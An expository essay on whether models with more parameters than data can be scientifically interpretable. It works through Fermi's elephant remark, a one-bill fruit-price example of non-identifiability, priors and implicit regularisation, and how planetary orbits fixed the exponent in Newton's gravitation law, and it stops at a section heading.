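# Can a model with more parameters than data be scientifically interpretable?

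## Models, parameters and two kinds of interpretability

Scientists often test a theory by turning it into a mathematical model and comparing the model's output with measurements. Many models contain numbers that the theory doesn't specify, and the modeller adjusts these until the output matches. Having more of these numbers usually makes a match easier to get, and physicists have long held that an easy match is weak evidence for the theory. The best-known statement of that view comes from a conversation in spring 1953 between Enrico Fermi, then studying the forces inside atomic nuclei at Chicago, and Freeman Dyson, a young professor of theoretical physics at Cornell.

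Dyson and a group of students had calculated how mesons, a kind of short-lived particle, scatter off protons. Their results agreed fairly well with Fermi's measurements, so Dyson went to Chicago to show him. As Dyson (2004) recalled in the essay *A meeting with Enrico Fermi*, Fermi told him that a calculation should rest on a clear physical picture or a consistent mathematical formalism, and that this one had neither. The nuclear forces were so strong that the calculation did not converge, and the group had reached finite answers only by using arbitrary cut-offs. Dyson asked whether the agreement with the measurements impressed him. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculation used, and Dyson counted four. Fermi then quoted his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, as saying "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that with a fifth he could make it wiggle its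 trunk.

Fermi was right about the theory. Mesons and protons consist of quarks, which nobody had thought of in 1953. In a 1998 recording, Web of Stories' *Fermi's rejection of our work*, Dyson called the agreement with experiment illusory. The theory's failure does not show that its four parameters were the problem, and Dyson credits Fermi's physical intuition for the judgment. The elephant remark supports the narrower claim that, with four adjustable parameters, the agreement gave little reason to believe the theory. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), make the same complaint about quantitative theories in general. Someone who sees a close match still needs to know which results the theory could not have matched, how firmly the data exclude those results, and how likely other outcomes were.

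The saying is a joke, and real attempts to draw the elephant have used more than four ordinary numbers. Jin and Yuan (2024), in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, report that the first attempt, in 1975, took more than 20 parameters to look reasonable. A 2010 drawing used four complex numbers, or eight ordinary ones. Their own elephant, seen from the front, is a sum of four cosine waves, but they also took its average radius from the picture, and they started with eight possible waves, four of which ended up with a coefficient of zero.

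Fermi objected to four parameters, and his worry would seem to apply much more strongly to some models now used in science, which have more parameters than measurements to fit them to. According to one argument, such a model can match its data in so many ways that the version the modeller ends up with reflects the modeller's own assumptions, and nobody can learn from its structure how the system works. The usual contrast is Newton's theory of gravitation. It has very few adjustable numbers, so, the argument goes, we do learn something about nature from its close fit to the motions of the planets. The question is whether this argument is right, and whether a person can learn how some part of the world works by studying a model with more parameters than data.

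### Ten points, a line and a curve

Suppose someone hangs ten weights from a spring, one at a time, in equal steps from one unit to ten, and records how far the spring stretches each time. Each reading is an observation, meaning one independent measurement, so copying a reading does not add an observation. The ruler is hard to read, so each reading has a random error of about a millimetre. The spring stretches by one centimetre per unit of weight, but the experimenter does not know this.

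A model, in this case, is a formula that turns a weight *w* into a predicted stretch. The obvious candidate is a straight line:

stretch = *a* + *b* × *w*

The parameters are *a* and *b*, the numbers that the experimenter adjusts to make the model match the data. The experimenter usually chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the model's predictions and the readings. The model's fit is how closely it reproduces those ten readings. The line will fit well but not perfectly, because reading errors scatter the points a little to either side of it.

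A ninth-degree polynomial has more terms:

stretch = *c*₀ + *c*₁*w* + *c*₂*w*² + … + *c*₉*w*⁹

That makes ten parameters for ten observations, and exactly one curve of this form passes through all ten points. The polynomial would have fit ten random numbers just as perfectly. Its flexibility, the range of data patterns it could have matched, covers every possible set of ten readings, so the perfect fit is no evidence about the spring.

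Now the experimenter hangs an eleventh weight, one unit heavier than the tenth. Held-out prediction is a model's accuracy on data like this new reading, which played no part in the fitting. The true stretch is 110 millimetres. The line will typically miss it by about 0.7 millimetres and the polynomial by about 430 millimetres, although both were fitted to the same ten readings. Extending the polynomial to the eleventh weight means multiplying the ten readings by numbers as large as 252, then adding and subtracting the results. An error of one millimetre in the sixth reading therefore moves the polynomial's prediction by 252 millimetres, compared with 0.13 millimetres for the line's. The polynomial has fitted the reading errors as well as the behaviour of the spring, which statisticians call overfitting.

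Adding one more term would make the polynomial overparameterised, meaning that it would have more adjustable parameters (eleven) than independent observations (ten). Infinitely many tenth-degree polynomials pass through all ten points and differ everywhere else, so anyone who reports one of them must have chosen it for some reason other than its fit. Held-out prediction can get worse as parameters are added, but it improves again for some very large models, a pattern called double descent.

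### What a neural network is

Most of the argument about overparameterised models today concerns neural networks. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) give a small example with data on students in Portuguese schools. They first fit a line that predicts a student's mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, from the grade in Portuguese. A student with an average Portuguese grade gets a prediction of 10.46, and each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction.

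They then fit a three-layer network that uses all the student's recorded attributes, such as age and parents' education. The first layer takes these as a list of numbers and computes many weighted sums of them. It adds a constant to each sum and passes the result through a simple fixed function (a common one leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero). The next layer does the same to these outputs with its own weights and constants, and the last layer produces the predicted grade. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

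During training, a computer sets the parameters automatically, starting from more or less arbitrary values. It runs the network on students whose grades are already known, measures the error, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce that error, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the helpful direction. It repeats this many times. This procedure is called gradient descent, and people train very large networks in broadly the same way.

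On students left out of the training, the network's mean squared error was 8.9, against 16.0 for the line. The typical error fell from four grade points to about three, although some of that gain must come from the extra inputs, since the line used only the Portuguese grade. The line's parameter of 0.77 represents something outside the model, the strength of the association between two grades, but a single weight in the network has no known counterpart of this kind. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that a high value for such a weight might raise, lower or not change the predicted grade, depending on all the other weights.

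### Grasping the model and learning about the world

People can mean different things when they call a model "interpretable". Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, call a model intrinsically interpretable when a person can understand how it works, and externally interpretable when it gives insight into the system it models, so that people can read its parts as facts about that system. Newton's law of gravitation is interpretable in both senses, because it is short enough to follow and its masses, distance and force all stand for real quantities.

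Intrinsic interpretability depends partly on the person trying to understand the model. Dubova and colleagues mention a model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons, which is hard to follow neuron by neuron but much easier to understand for someone who thinks about it in terms of brain areas. External interpretability depends on how the model relates to the world, so a model can be easy to understand without being externally interpretable.

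Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues analysed the prices of 265 LEGO sets in Bayesian Spectacles' *What Determines the Price of LEGO Sets?* (2023). The price rises with the minimum age printed on the box. A regression with that one input is about as easy to understand as a model can be, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that LEGO charges more because the customer is older, when sets for older children also have more pieces. Once the analysts allowed for the number of pieces, the association between age and price turned negative, with a partial correlation of −0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among sets with equally many pieces, those for younger children tended to cost more. Bigger bricks for small children might explain this, so the analysts also allowed for the weight of the set. The partial correlation was then 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

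The one-variable model can help a shopper who sees only the age on the box, because a higher age predicts a higher price. But it is a mistake to read the model's slope as the effect of age on price, because the slope also includes the effect of the number of pieces, which the modeller left out.

Dubova and colleagues conclude that a modeller often has to make a model more complex before it can represent the world faithfully. The LEGO data partly support this. Leaving out the number of pieces was plainly a mistake, but adding variables did not settle the answer, because even with only four variables the sign of the association still depended on the modeller's choices. It became positive again, at 0.23, when the analysts replaced price, number of pieces and weight with their logarithms, a standard step for quantities with a few very large values.

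The dispute over overparameterised models concerns external interpretability. Anyone who has trained a network can look up every weight and repeat every calculation, and with enough work may come to understand how it produces its outputs. That would be knowledge about the network. Whether it would also be knowledge about students or planets is a separate question, and those who argue from surplus parameters say it would not. In practice the two kinds of interpretability are connected, because someone who cannot understand the parts of a model will struggle to check whether they correspond to anything.

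People look to external interpretability for understanding. Philosophers have more careful accounts, but as a working definition, a person understands a system if they grasp why it behaves as it does well enough to say what would happen if someone changed it. By that standard, the one-variable LEGO model gives no understanding of prices, because a person who trusted it would expect that LEGO could charge more for the same box by printing a higher age on it. A feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to actual understanding. Dubova and colleagues cite a study in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a single-variable linear regression without noticing.

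### Few components, or little flexibility

People who distrust large models tend to say they prefer simple ones, but "simple" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model has few meaningful components, such as causes or mechanisms, or that it has little flexibility, so that only a narrow range of data would have matched it. The hypothesis that a new drug does nothing is simple in the second sense, because any clear effect would count against it. The hypothesis that the drug has some effect, of any size and in either direction, is much more flexible, because it is compatible with nearly every result.

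Models with few components often have little flexibility too. In a regression, for example, each added input is another component and brings another coefficient to adjust. But a model can have many components and still be inflexible if they leave nothing to adjust. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons and light interact. Dyson had worked on it with great success in the late 1940s, before applying the same techniques to mesons.

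The theory's most precise test is the electron's magnetic moment, roughly its strength as a tiny magnet. Physicists write this as a number *g*/2 and calculate it as a series:

*g*/2 = 1 + *C*₂(α/π) + *C*₄(α/π)² + *C*₆(α/π)³ + *C*₈(α/π)⁴ + *C*₁₀(α/π)⁵ + …

Here α is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. The full formula also includes a few small corrections for other particles and forces. The coefficients follow from the theory, but calculating them takes an enormous amount of work. According to *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (2024), *C*₁₀ alone receives contributions from 12,672 Feynman diagrams, each representing an integral to evaluate. By number of components, this is one of the least simple calculations in science.

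Yet almost nothing in the calculation can be adjusted. The coefficients depend on the mass ratios of the electron and its heavier relatives, and the series depends on α, but physicists get these values from other experiments. When two groups calculated slightly different values of *C*₁₀, they had to compare their integrals diagram by diagram, because they could not settle the matter by choosing the value that agreed better with the electron. *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (Fan, Myers and colleagues, 2022) reports a *g*/2 of 1.00115965218059 for a single trapped electron, which agrees with the theory to about one part in a trillion. The two best measurements of α disagree, which limits the precision of the test. With a corrected *C*₁₀, *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) puts the remaining gap between theory and measurement at 36 ± 16 parts in 10¹⁴, which is small enough to count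 as agreement.

Fermi's complaint about the meson calculation was therefore about its flexibility, which a count of components would not have shown. The source of α's value matters too. Fan and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse, using their measured magnetic moment to solve for α. This is a sensible way to get a precise value, but a physicist who then put this α back into the series would automatically recover the measured magnetic moment, just as the ninth-degree polynomial recovers its ten readings. The physicist would need some other measurement to test the theory.

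## The argument that surplus parameters record the modeller's assumptions

Fermi thought that a close fit gave him little reason to believe Dyson's theory. The argument against overparameterised models goes further. It allows that such a model may predict well, and concludes that a person still can't learn how the system works from the values its parameters ended up with. It runs as follows:

1. A model with more parameters than independent observations can fit them equally well with many different settings of its parameters.
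2. The data do not favour any of these settings over the others, so something else determines which one the modeller gets: the form of the model, a prior, a penalty, the starting point or the training procedure.
3. Where the equally good settings differ, the features of the one the modeller gets come from that choice.
4. The choice expresses the modeller's assumptions and is not evidence about the system.
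5. To interpret a model scientifically is to read its features as evidence about the system.

Therefore, nobody can scientifically interpret the features on which the equally good settings differ.

Here, a setting is one value for every parameter. A feature is anything that can be calculated from a setting, such as the value of one parameter, its sign, a combination of several parameters or the model's prediction for a new input. A prior is a probability distribution that gives the plausibility of each setting before the data come in. A penalty is a quantity, such as the sum of the squared parameters, that the fitting procedure keeps small alongside the error. Adding a penalty is a form of regularisation.

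The conclusion covers only the features on which the good fits disagree. The premises do not imply that we can learn nothing from an overparameterised model, but it is easy to forget this restriction and think they do.

### Who has argued it

Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, comes close to this conclusion with a different argument. Mitra accepts that neural networks often reproduce their training data exactly, errors included, and still predict new data well. The paper describes a simpler method, a weighted average of nearby data points, that passes through every noisy point yet approaches the best possible predictions as the amount of data grows. But Mitra thinks physics advanced because physicists ignored most of what they could see and concentrated on a few well-chosen details. Overparameterised models provide no method for selecting such details, so Mitra considers them unsuitable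 for scientific theorizing, however well they predict.

Mitra also describes theoretical physics as an approach with strong priors and machine learning as one with weak priors. This is compatible with the claim that a network records its modeller's assumptions, though the two seem at odds. Strong assumptions leave little to be determined by fitting, while weak ones leave many settings open. Even a slight preference among those settings, perhaps one the modeller never thought about, is then enough to determine the result.

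Jost (2018), in *Object oriented models vs. data analysis*, is closer to premises 2 and 4. Jost holds that a good fit cannot prove a model with many free parameters correct, and that structural assumptions such as sparsity (that most of the parameters are zero) "do not come from the data at hand". The complaint is older in environmental modelling. Saltelli (2017), in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?*, traces it to hydrogeologists, who noticed that modellers with enough parameters could produce almost any behaviour they wanted, often with plausible-looking values. Checking that the fitted values look reasonable therefore doesn't solve the problem.

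The most concrete version of this argument comes from a microbial ecology paper, *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* (Castro, Vida and colleagues, 2025), which examines a standard model of how bacterial species affect one another's growth. For *N* species, the model has *N* growth rates and *N*² interaction coefficients, and the sign of each coefficient shows whether one species helps or harms another. Biologists fit these parameters to curves of each species' abundance over time. A curve may contain hundreds of readings, but Castro and colleagues show that a formula with five adjustable numbers describes a typical curve reasonably well, so they count at most five independent pieces of information per species. Ten species would then give at most 50 pieces of information for 110 parameters.

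They tested this on simulated communities, where they knew the true coefficients, and added random errors of about 1% to the abundances. The fitted curves looked good in every case. The expected number of coefficients with the wrong sign was 0.5 out of 9 with three species, 1.8 out of 16 with four, and 7.8 out of 25 with five. Random guessing would get 12.5 of those 25 wrong. A biologist who used the five-species model to tell which species help or harm each other would get nearly a third of the effects wrong.

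These results support the argument's conclusion better than its first premise. The three-species model had 12 parameters and about 15 pieces of information, so it was not overparameterised by this count, yet with errors of 2% the chance of at least one wrong sign was 94%. The problem evidently starts before the parameters outnumber the data. Castro and colleagues also grant that enough sufficiently precise data would identify every coefficient, meaning that only one value of each would fit. Their parameter settings fit equally well only to within the errors.

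*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar argument about people's explanations of neural networks. It argues that several incompatible explanations can fit a network's behaviour equally well, and that researchers then choose among them by preferences they rarely check. The title refers to a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparent responses to photographs of people.

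### Why the first three premises hold for linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results. Suppose it has *p* parameters, which together form a list *w*, and that someone fits it to *n* observations, with *p* larger than *n*. Each observation supplies one equation that the parameters should satisfy. Write these equations together as

*Xw* = *y*

where *X* is a table with one row of inputs for each observation, and *y* is the list of measured outputs.

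The null space of *X* is the set of all parameter changes *z* that leave every fitted prediction the same, meaning *Xz* = 0. If *w*\* fits the data exactly, then so does *w*\* + *z*, because *X*(*w*\* + *z*) = *Xw*\* + *Xz* = *y* + 0. If another setting *w* also fits exactly, then *X*(*w* − *w*\*) = *y* − *y* = 0, so *w* − *w*\* is in the null space. The set of exact fits therefore consists of *w*\* plus each member of the null space.

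This set is large. Each equation can remove at most one dimension from the space of possible settings, so the null space has at least *p* − *n* dimensions. A model with 1,000 parameters and 100 observations has at least 900 independent directions in which the modeller could move the parameters, as far as they like, without changing the fit. That proves premise 1. (If no setting fits exactly, the same proof applies to the settings that fit best.)

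Premise 2 follows because no measure of fit can separate these settings. Any such measure compares the predictions *Xw* with the measurements *y*, and *Xw* is the same for every setting. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of "bias" as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than consistency with the data. A modeller who reports one setting must have had such a bias, now usually called an inductive bias, even if it was only the habit of using a particular computer program.

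As for premise 3, suppose some feature has the value 2 in one exact fit and −7 in another. The data are compatible with both values, so the feature came out as 2 because of whatever led the modeller to the first fit rather than the second.

### One bill, two prices

Suppose a shopper buys one apple and two pears and pays 5 euros, and the bill shows only the total. A linear model of the bill has two parameters, the price of an apple, *w*₁, and the price of a pear, *w*₂. There is one observation:

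*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5

Adding 2 to *w*₁ and subtracting 1 from *w*₂ leaves the total unchanged, so the null space consists of all multiples of (2, −1). One exact fit is (1, 2), and every other exact fit is (1, 2) + *s* × (2, −1) for some number *s*.

One common choice is the setting with the smallest squared length, *w*₁² + *w*₂². For the exact fits this equals 5 + 5*s*², which is smallest when *s* is zero, giving (1, 2). Another is the setting with the smallest sum of absolute values, |*w*₁| + |*w*₂|. Raising the price of a pear by one euro adds twice as much to the bill as raising the price of an apple by one euro, so the smallest sum that reaches 5 sets the apple price to zero and gives (0, 2.5).

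The modeller could instead start from a guess, such as (3, 0), and use gradient descent. This guess predicts a bill of 3 euros, 2 too low. Gradient descent raises each price in proportion to the shortfall and to the quantity bought. With a step size of 0.1, the prices go to (3.2, 0.4), then to (3.3, 0.6), and approach (3.4, 0.8) as the shortfall halves with each step.

All three settings match the bill exactly. They give different predictions for a new input, (2, −1), which would mean buying two apples and returning a pear for a refund.

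| How the modeller chooses | Prices (*w*₁, *w*₂) | One apple and two pears | Two apples, minus one pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared length | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | (0, 2.5) | 5 | −2.5 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 5 | 6 |

In the last row, the model already predicted 6 for two apples minus a pear at the initial guess of (3, 0), before any fitting, and it predicted 6 at every step of training. Zhao (2026) shows why in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Each step of gradient descent on a linear model changes the parameters by a combination of the rows of *X*, and these rows are at right angles to the null space. Training therefore never moves the parameters along the null space. It ends at the exact fit closest to the starting point, and *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) points out that a modeller could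 reach every exact fit in this way by varying where the training starts.

Starting from (0, 0) gives (1, 2), the same answer as the rule about squared length, although nobody asked for a short solution. Researchers call this kind of unrequested preference implicit regularisation. It can depend on details that seem unimportant, such as how the parameters are stored. Zhao considers a modeller who stores the square root of each parameter and runs gradient descent on the square roots. The formula for the bill and the error for any given prices stay the same, but a price near zero now changes very slowly, and training from a small positive start leads towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. If both prices start at 0.0001 euros and the steps are small, they end up at about (0.016, 2.492).

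One choice can also override another. If the modeller adds a small penalty on the squared parameters and trains for long enough, gradient descent ends up close to (1, 2) from any starting point, according to a general result in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). The guess of (3, 0) then makes no difference.

The example also shows that premise 3 is a little too strong as it stands. If the bill had been 10 euros, the rule about squared length would have given (2, 4), so the fitted price of an apple does depend on the data. It is possible to separate the two influences:

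*w*₁ = (*w*₁ + 2*w*₂)/5 + 2(2*w*₁ − *w*₂)/5

The bill fixes the first term at 1 but does not constrain the second. In the three fits the second term is 0, −1 and 2.4, so the apple prices are 1, 0 and 3.4. Features that differ between good fits come partly from the modeller's choice and usually partly from the data.

### The same bill with a prior

A Bayesian would object that nobody has to pick a single setting. They would start with a prior over all the prices, update it on the bill, and report the whole resulting distribution. This represents the uncertainty more accurately, but it doesn't supply the information missing from the bill.

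Suppose the shopper's prior for each price is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on 2 euros with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two prices are independent. Consider the combinations

*S* = *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ and *U* = 2*w*₁ − *w*₂

*S* is the bill that the shopper saw, and *U* is the price of two apples minus the price of a pear. Because the two fruit prices have equal variances, the covariance of *S* and *U* is 2 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, and since the distributions are Gaussian, *S* and *U* are independent. Seeing the bill therefore leaves the belief about *U* unchanged, centred on 2 with a standard deviation of about 2.24. This would still be true if the till made random errors, because the bill would still depend on the prices only through *S*.

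The beliefs about the separate prices do change. The apple goes from 2 ± 1 to 1.8 ± 0.89, and the pear from 2 ± 1 to 1.6 ± 0.45. In a sense the shopper has learned something about each price from the data, but only through *S*. The remaining uncertainty about *U* also comes from the shopper's initial beliefs. A shopper who began with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each price would report *U* to within 0.22 instead of 2.24 after seeing the same bill.

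With a different prior, the bill can change the belief about *U*. Suppose the shopper is less sure of the price of pears and gives it a standard deviation of 2. The bill was a euro lower than expected, and the shopper will attribute most of the difference to the pears, so the expected value of *U* rises from 2 to about 2.35. Under the definition used in *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025), a parameter is unidentifiable if the data add nothing to what a person believes about it once they know the identifiable part. The data can still change the person's overall belief about it. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes cases in which a prior makes a parameter identifiable that the data alone would not identify.

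A defender of the argument can accept all this, since the bill changed the belief about *U* in the second case only because the shopper supplied a prior that linked *U* to *S*. Whether that link is a mere assumption depends on why the shopper was less sure about pears.

### What all the good fits share

In all three settings in the table, and in every other exact fit, *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ is 5 because the bill fixes that sum. The predicted price of three apples and six pears is therefore always 15 euros. In general, a weighted sum of the parameters has the same value in every exact fit if and only if its list of weights is a linear combination of the rows of *X*. For any other input, the prediction depends on which fit is chosen. Three apples and a pear, for example, amount to the original basket plus the input (2, −1). The bill fixes the price of the basket at 5 euros, but the three settings give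 the second part values of 0, −2.5 and 6, so the predicted totals are 5, 2.5 and 11 euros.

This matters for premise 5, which describes what *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) calls "explainability", the ability to associate a model's learned parameters, or functions of them, with knowledge of the field. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a stricter ideal, in which each element of a model represents something in the world, and say that machine-learning models generally don't meet it. The model of the bill doesn't meet it either, but it does fit the definition of explainability, because that definition allows functions of parameters. The function *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ stands for something real, and a person can read it off any of the exact fits, wherever the training started.

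So data can be informative even when a model's parameters are not identifiable. The shopper also learned something about each price separately. Prices are not negative, so the bill shows that an apple costs between 0 and 5 euros and a pear between 0 and 2.50. The price of two apples minus the price of a pear must then be between −2.50 and 10 euros. These ranges are wide, but before the bill arrived the shopper could not have ruled out an apple at 50 euros.

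The natural remedy is to report what the good fits have in common instead of picking one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that the evidence about a neural network supports a class of explanations consistent with it, not a unique true one. Castro and colleagues recommend that ecologists report a distribution of interaction coefficients. They also simplified a model of a simulated four-species community by removing 6 of its 20 parameters. The simplified model still fit all four curves well, and the remaining parameters were much better determined. They warn that the simplified model is only as good as its data, and that a new kind of experiment could make some of the removed parameters matter again.

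This remedy is much harder to apply to a large network. The null space of a linear model is easy to compute, but there is no comparably simple way to find all the parameter settings of a neural network that fit its data. A researcher can instead train several networks from different starting points and look for features that recur. This can expose features that depend on the starting point, but not features that depend on something all the runs shared, such as the penalty. Training on the fruit bill with the same small penalty from a hundred different starting points would give almost the same price for an apple every time, but the agreement would come from the penalty and so would not be evidence of the apple's actual price.

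### Whether the assumptions can have evidence behind them

Premise 4 contains two claims, that the choice expresses assumptions and that it is not evidence about the system. The first is doubtful for neural networks. Nobody believes that the arbitrary starting values used in training describe the world. Similarly, a modeller who works with the square roots of the parameters for convenience has not assumed that most of the parameters are zero. Fitted features that depend on such choices are accidental and do not reflect the modeller's assumptions, but this makes them no better as evidence about the system.

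The second claim is the important one, and it is false for some choices. Suppose an earlier bill, for one apple and one pear bought on different days, had shown the shopper that the two cost the same. The shopper could then assume that *w*₁ = *w*₂, and the new bill would give a price of about 1.67 euros for each. This assumption comes from evidence about prices, though not from the new bill. A modeller's prior or penalty can likewise contain what people have learned from other data. Premise 4 holds only if "not evidence" means "not evidence from these observations", but the conclusion needs a stronger claim.

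If a system is known to be sparse, its parameters can be recovered from far fewer measurements than there are parameters. Suppose that only *k* of a system's *m* parameters are not zero, but nobody knows which. Zhao cites a result from compressed sensing that, for many kinds of random measurement, the number needed to recover all *m* parameters is on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*). With a million parameters, of which 100 are not zero, this is about 900, up to a constant factor. The equations alone leave more than 999,000 directions undetermined, yet the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is the true one. The method depends on the system being sparse and the measurements being suitable. Jost gives an example where there is a reason to expect sparsity, a recording of a crowded room in which only a few people are speaking. In other cases, Jost says, there is no guarantee that anything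 in the system matches the assumption.

Where no such reason exists, the modeller can still test the assumption by held-out prediction. In the model with 1,000 parameters and 100 observations, suppose the modeller chose a setting by some rule, such as the smallest sum of absolute values. If that setting also predicts 50 further observations that vary in directions the first 100 did not cover, and settings chosen by other rules fail, the result is evidence for the rule. It also gives some support to the values the rule assigns in the 850 directions that are still open. The strength of that support depends on whether those directions resemble the tested ones, which the modeller may not know.

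Other kinds of measurement can also provide a test. *When the optimal is not the best* (2010) fitted a six-parameter model of tumour growth, in which each parameter stands for a physiological mechanism, to data generated from a three-parameter curve with added errors. The paper warns that such a model can fit perfectly with physiologically unrealistic parameter values. A biologist who looked only at the growth curve would not notice that the values were unrealistic, but could find out by measuring one of the mechanisms directly.

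A sceptic might reply that this only moves the problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that people commonly justify an inductive bias by its earlier successes, but that expecting those successes to continue takes a further bias, which experience cannot supply. This is true of all learning from experience. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) notes in its discussion of physics that researchers can choose their bias but cannot avoid having one. Someone who fits a straight line to the stretch of a spring also makes a choice that the data did not force. The slope of that line can still be interpreted, so an assumption does not by itself make a model's features uninterpretable.

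The ten readings could at least have shown that the line was wrong. If the spring had stretched less and less with each added weight, no choice of *a* and *b* would have fitted, and the experimenter would have had to give up the straight line. When a model can fit anything, as the ninth-degree polynomial can, the fit tests none of its assumptions, and any evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

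## What a close fit told astronomers about Newtonian gravitation

Newton's law of gravitation does have very few parameters. Two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, a distance *r* apart, attract each other with a force

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a single constant and the exponent is 2. But nobody can calculate where Mars will be next month from the law alone. An astronomer also needs a mass for each body and six numbers that describe its orbit, for example three for its position and three for its velocity on some chosen date. For the eight planets that makes 56 numbers, and the Sun's mass makes 57. (*G* does not add to the total, because the motions depend only on the product of *G* and each mass.) Dyson's meson calculation had four arbitrary parameters, so on a bare count Fermi ought to have been far more suspicious of the solar system.

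Astronomers had many observations from which to estimate these numbers. George Smith's *Closing the Loop*, an essay on how astronomers tested Newton's theory, describes the work behind the planetary tables that the American astronomer Simon Newcomb prepared in the 1890s. For the four inner planets, Newcomb used 62,000 positions recorded at thirteen observatories, going back to 1750, as well as older sightings of Mercury and Venus crossing the face of the Sun. That is more than a thousand positions for each of the 57 numbers. The positions were not fully independent, because observations from one instrument share its errors, and Newcomb also had to estimate quantities such as the speed of light. Even so, the model was far from overparameterised.

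Modern versions have many more parameters. *Constraining massless dilaton theory at Solar system scales* (2023) describes *INPOP*, a French model of the solar system that follows the main bodies and more than 14,000 asteroids. Its makers adjust its parameters by least squares. *Boosting decision trees for Main Belt Asteroid selection in planetary ephemerides* (2025) compares two versions that both fit the masses of nearly 200 asteroids. In the version with fewer asteroids, the uncertainties on the masses common to both were about 15% smaller on average. The paper also checks whether the fitted masses are physically reasonable and agree with independent estimates, which are checks a mass can fail because it is supposed to be the mass of a particular asteroid.

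Newton's theory combines a short, fixed law with many adjustable values for particular bodies. Astronomers could learn less about the law from a close fit if adjusting those values could hide an error in it.

### How the perihelion fixes the exponent

They could not have hidden an error in the exponent for long, because of a theorem about the perihelion, the point of a planet's orbit closest to the Sun.

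Suppose the Sun's pull fell off as distance to the power 2 + *d*, where *d* is a small number. Take a planet that circles the Sun at radius *a* with angular speed ω, and push it slightly outwards, to *a* + *x*, without changing its angular momentum. On the circle, the Sun's pull exactly balanced the outward (centrifugal) effect of the planet's motion. Both get weaker further out. The outward effect falls as the cube of the distance, so it drops by about 3ω²*x*, while the Sun's pull drops by about (2 + *d*)ω²*x*. The net outward acceleration is

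−3ω²*x* + (2 + *d*)ω²*x* = −(1 − *d*)ω²*x*

The minus sign means the planet falls back. It then overshoots and swings in and out like a weight on a spring, √(1 − *d*) times per orbit.

If *d* is zero, the planet makes exactly one swing per trip, and its perihelion stays in place. If *d* is slightly more than zero, the swing takes a little longer than the trip, so the planet travels through 360°/√(1 − *d*), or about 360° + 180° × *d*, from one perihelion to the next. The perihelion therefore advances by about 180*d* degrees (π*d* radians) on each revolution. Newton proved this for nearly circular orbits in Proposition 45 of Book I of the *Principia* (1687).

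The effect is large because it accumulates. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times a century. If the exponent were 2.01, its perihelion would advance by 1.8 degrees per orbit, or about two full circuits of the Sun a century. No choice of Mercury's six orbital numbers could cancel this advance, since they only describe where the planet starts. Mercury's perihelion actually advances by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Attributing all of this to the exponent, and none to the other planets, would still give an exponent of only about 2.000002.

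Newton inferred the inverse-square law not from the ellipse but from the relation between the planets' periods and their distances and, more precisely, from the absence of any observed drift in their aphelia, the points furthest from the Sun. If the drift is close to zero, the exponent must be close to 2, so small errors in the observations could cause only a limited error in the exponent. A close overall fit would not have been enough to establish the law. Smith lists seven methods of calculating planetary positions that Newton knew by 1680. All seven used ellipses and were accurate to about five arcminutes, a sixth of the Moon's apparent width, but they differed in how they placed a planet along its orbit. According to Smith, Newton knew that an orbit can be very nearly a Keplerian ellipse without the force being very nearly inverse-square. The known orbits were also almost circular. Even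 Mercury's, the most elongated, is only 2% narrower than it is long.

The physicist Emanuel Derman, in *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature*, is right that Newton did not measure forces at various distances and run a regression. But Derman also describes Newton's theories as plucked from his head, which understates the importance of Proposition 45. Given his laws of motion, Newton could use that proposition to infer the exponent in his law of gravitation from the planets' orbits.

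The Moon's orbit seemed to contradict the inverse-square law. Its perigee, the point closest to the Earth, advances by about three degrees a month, which would mean an exponent of almost 2.02 if the Earth were the only body pulling on the Moon. Newton attributed this motion to the Sun's pull, but could account for only half of it that way. In the 1740s the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut got the same result and proposed an extra term in the law of gravity. He then extended the original calculation to include smaller effects that everyone had left out, and found that the Sun's pull produced the whole motion, so the extra term was wrong even though it would have fitted the Moon's motion.

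### Neptune and Vulcan

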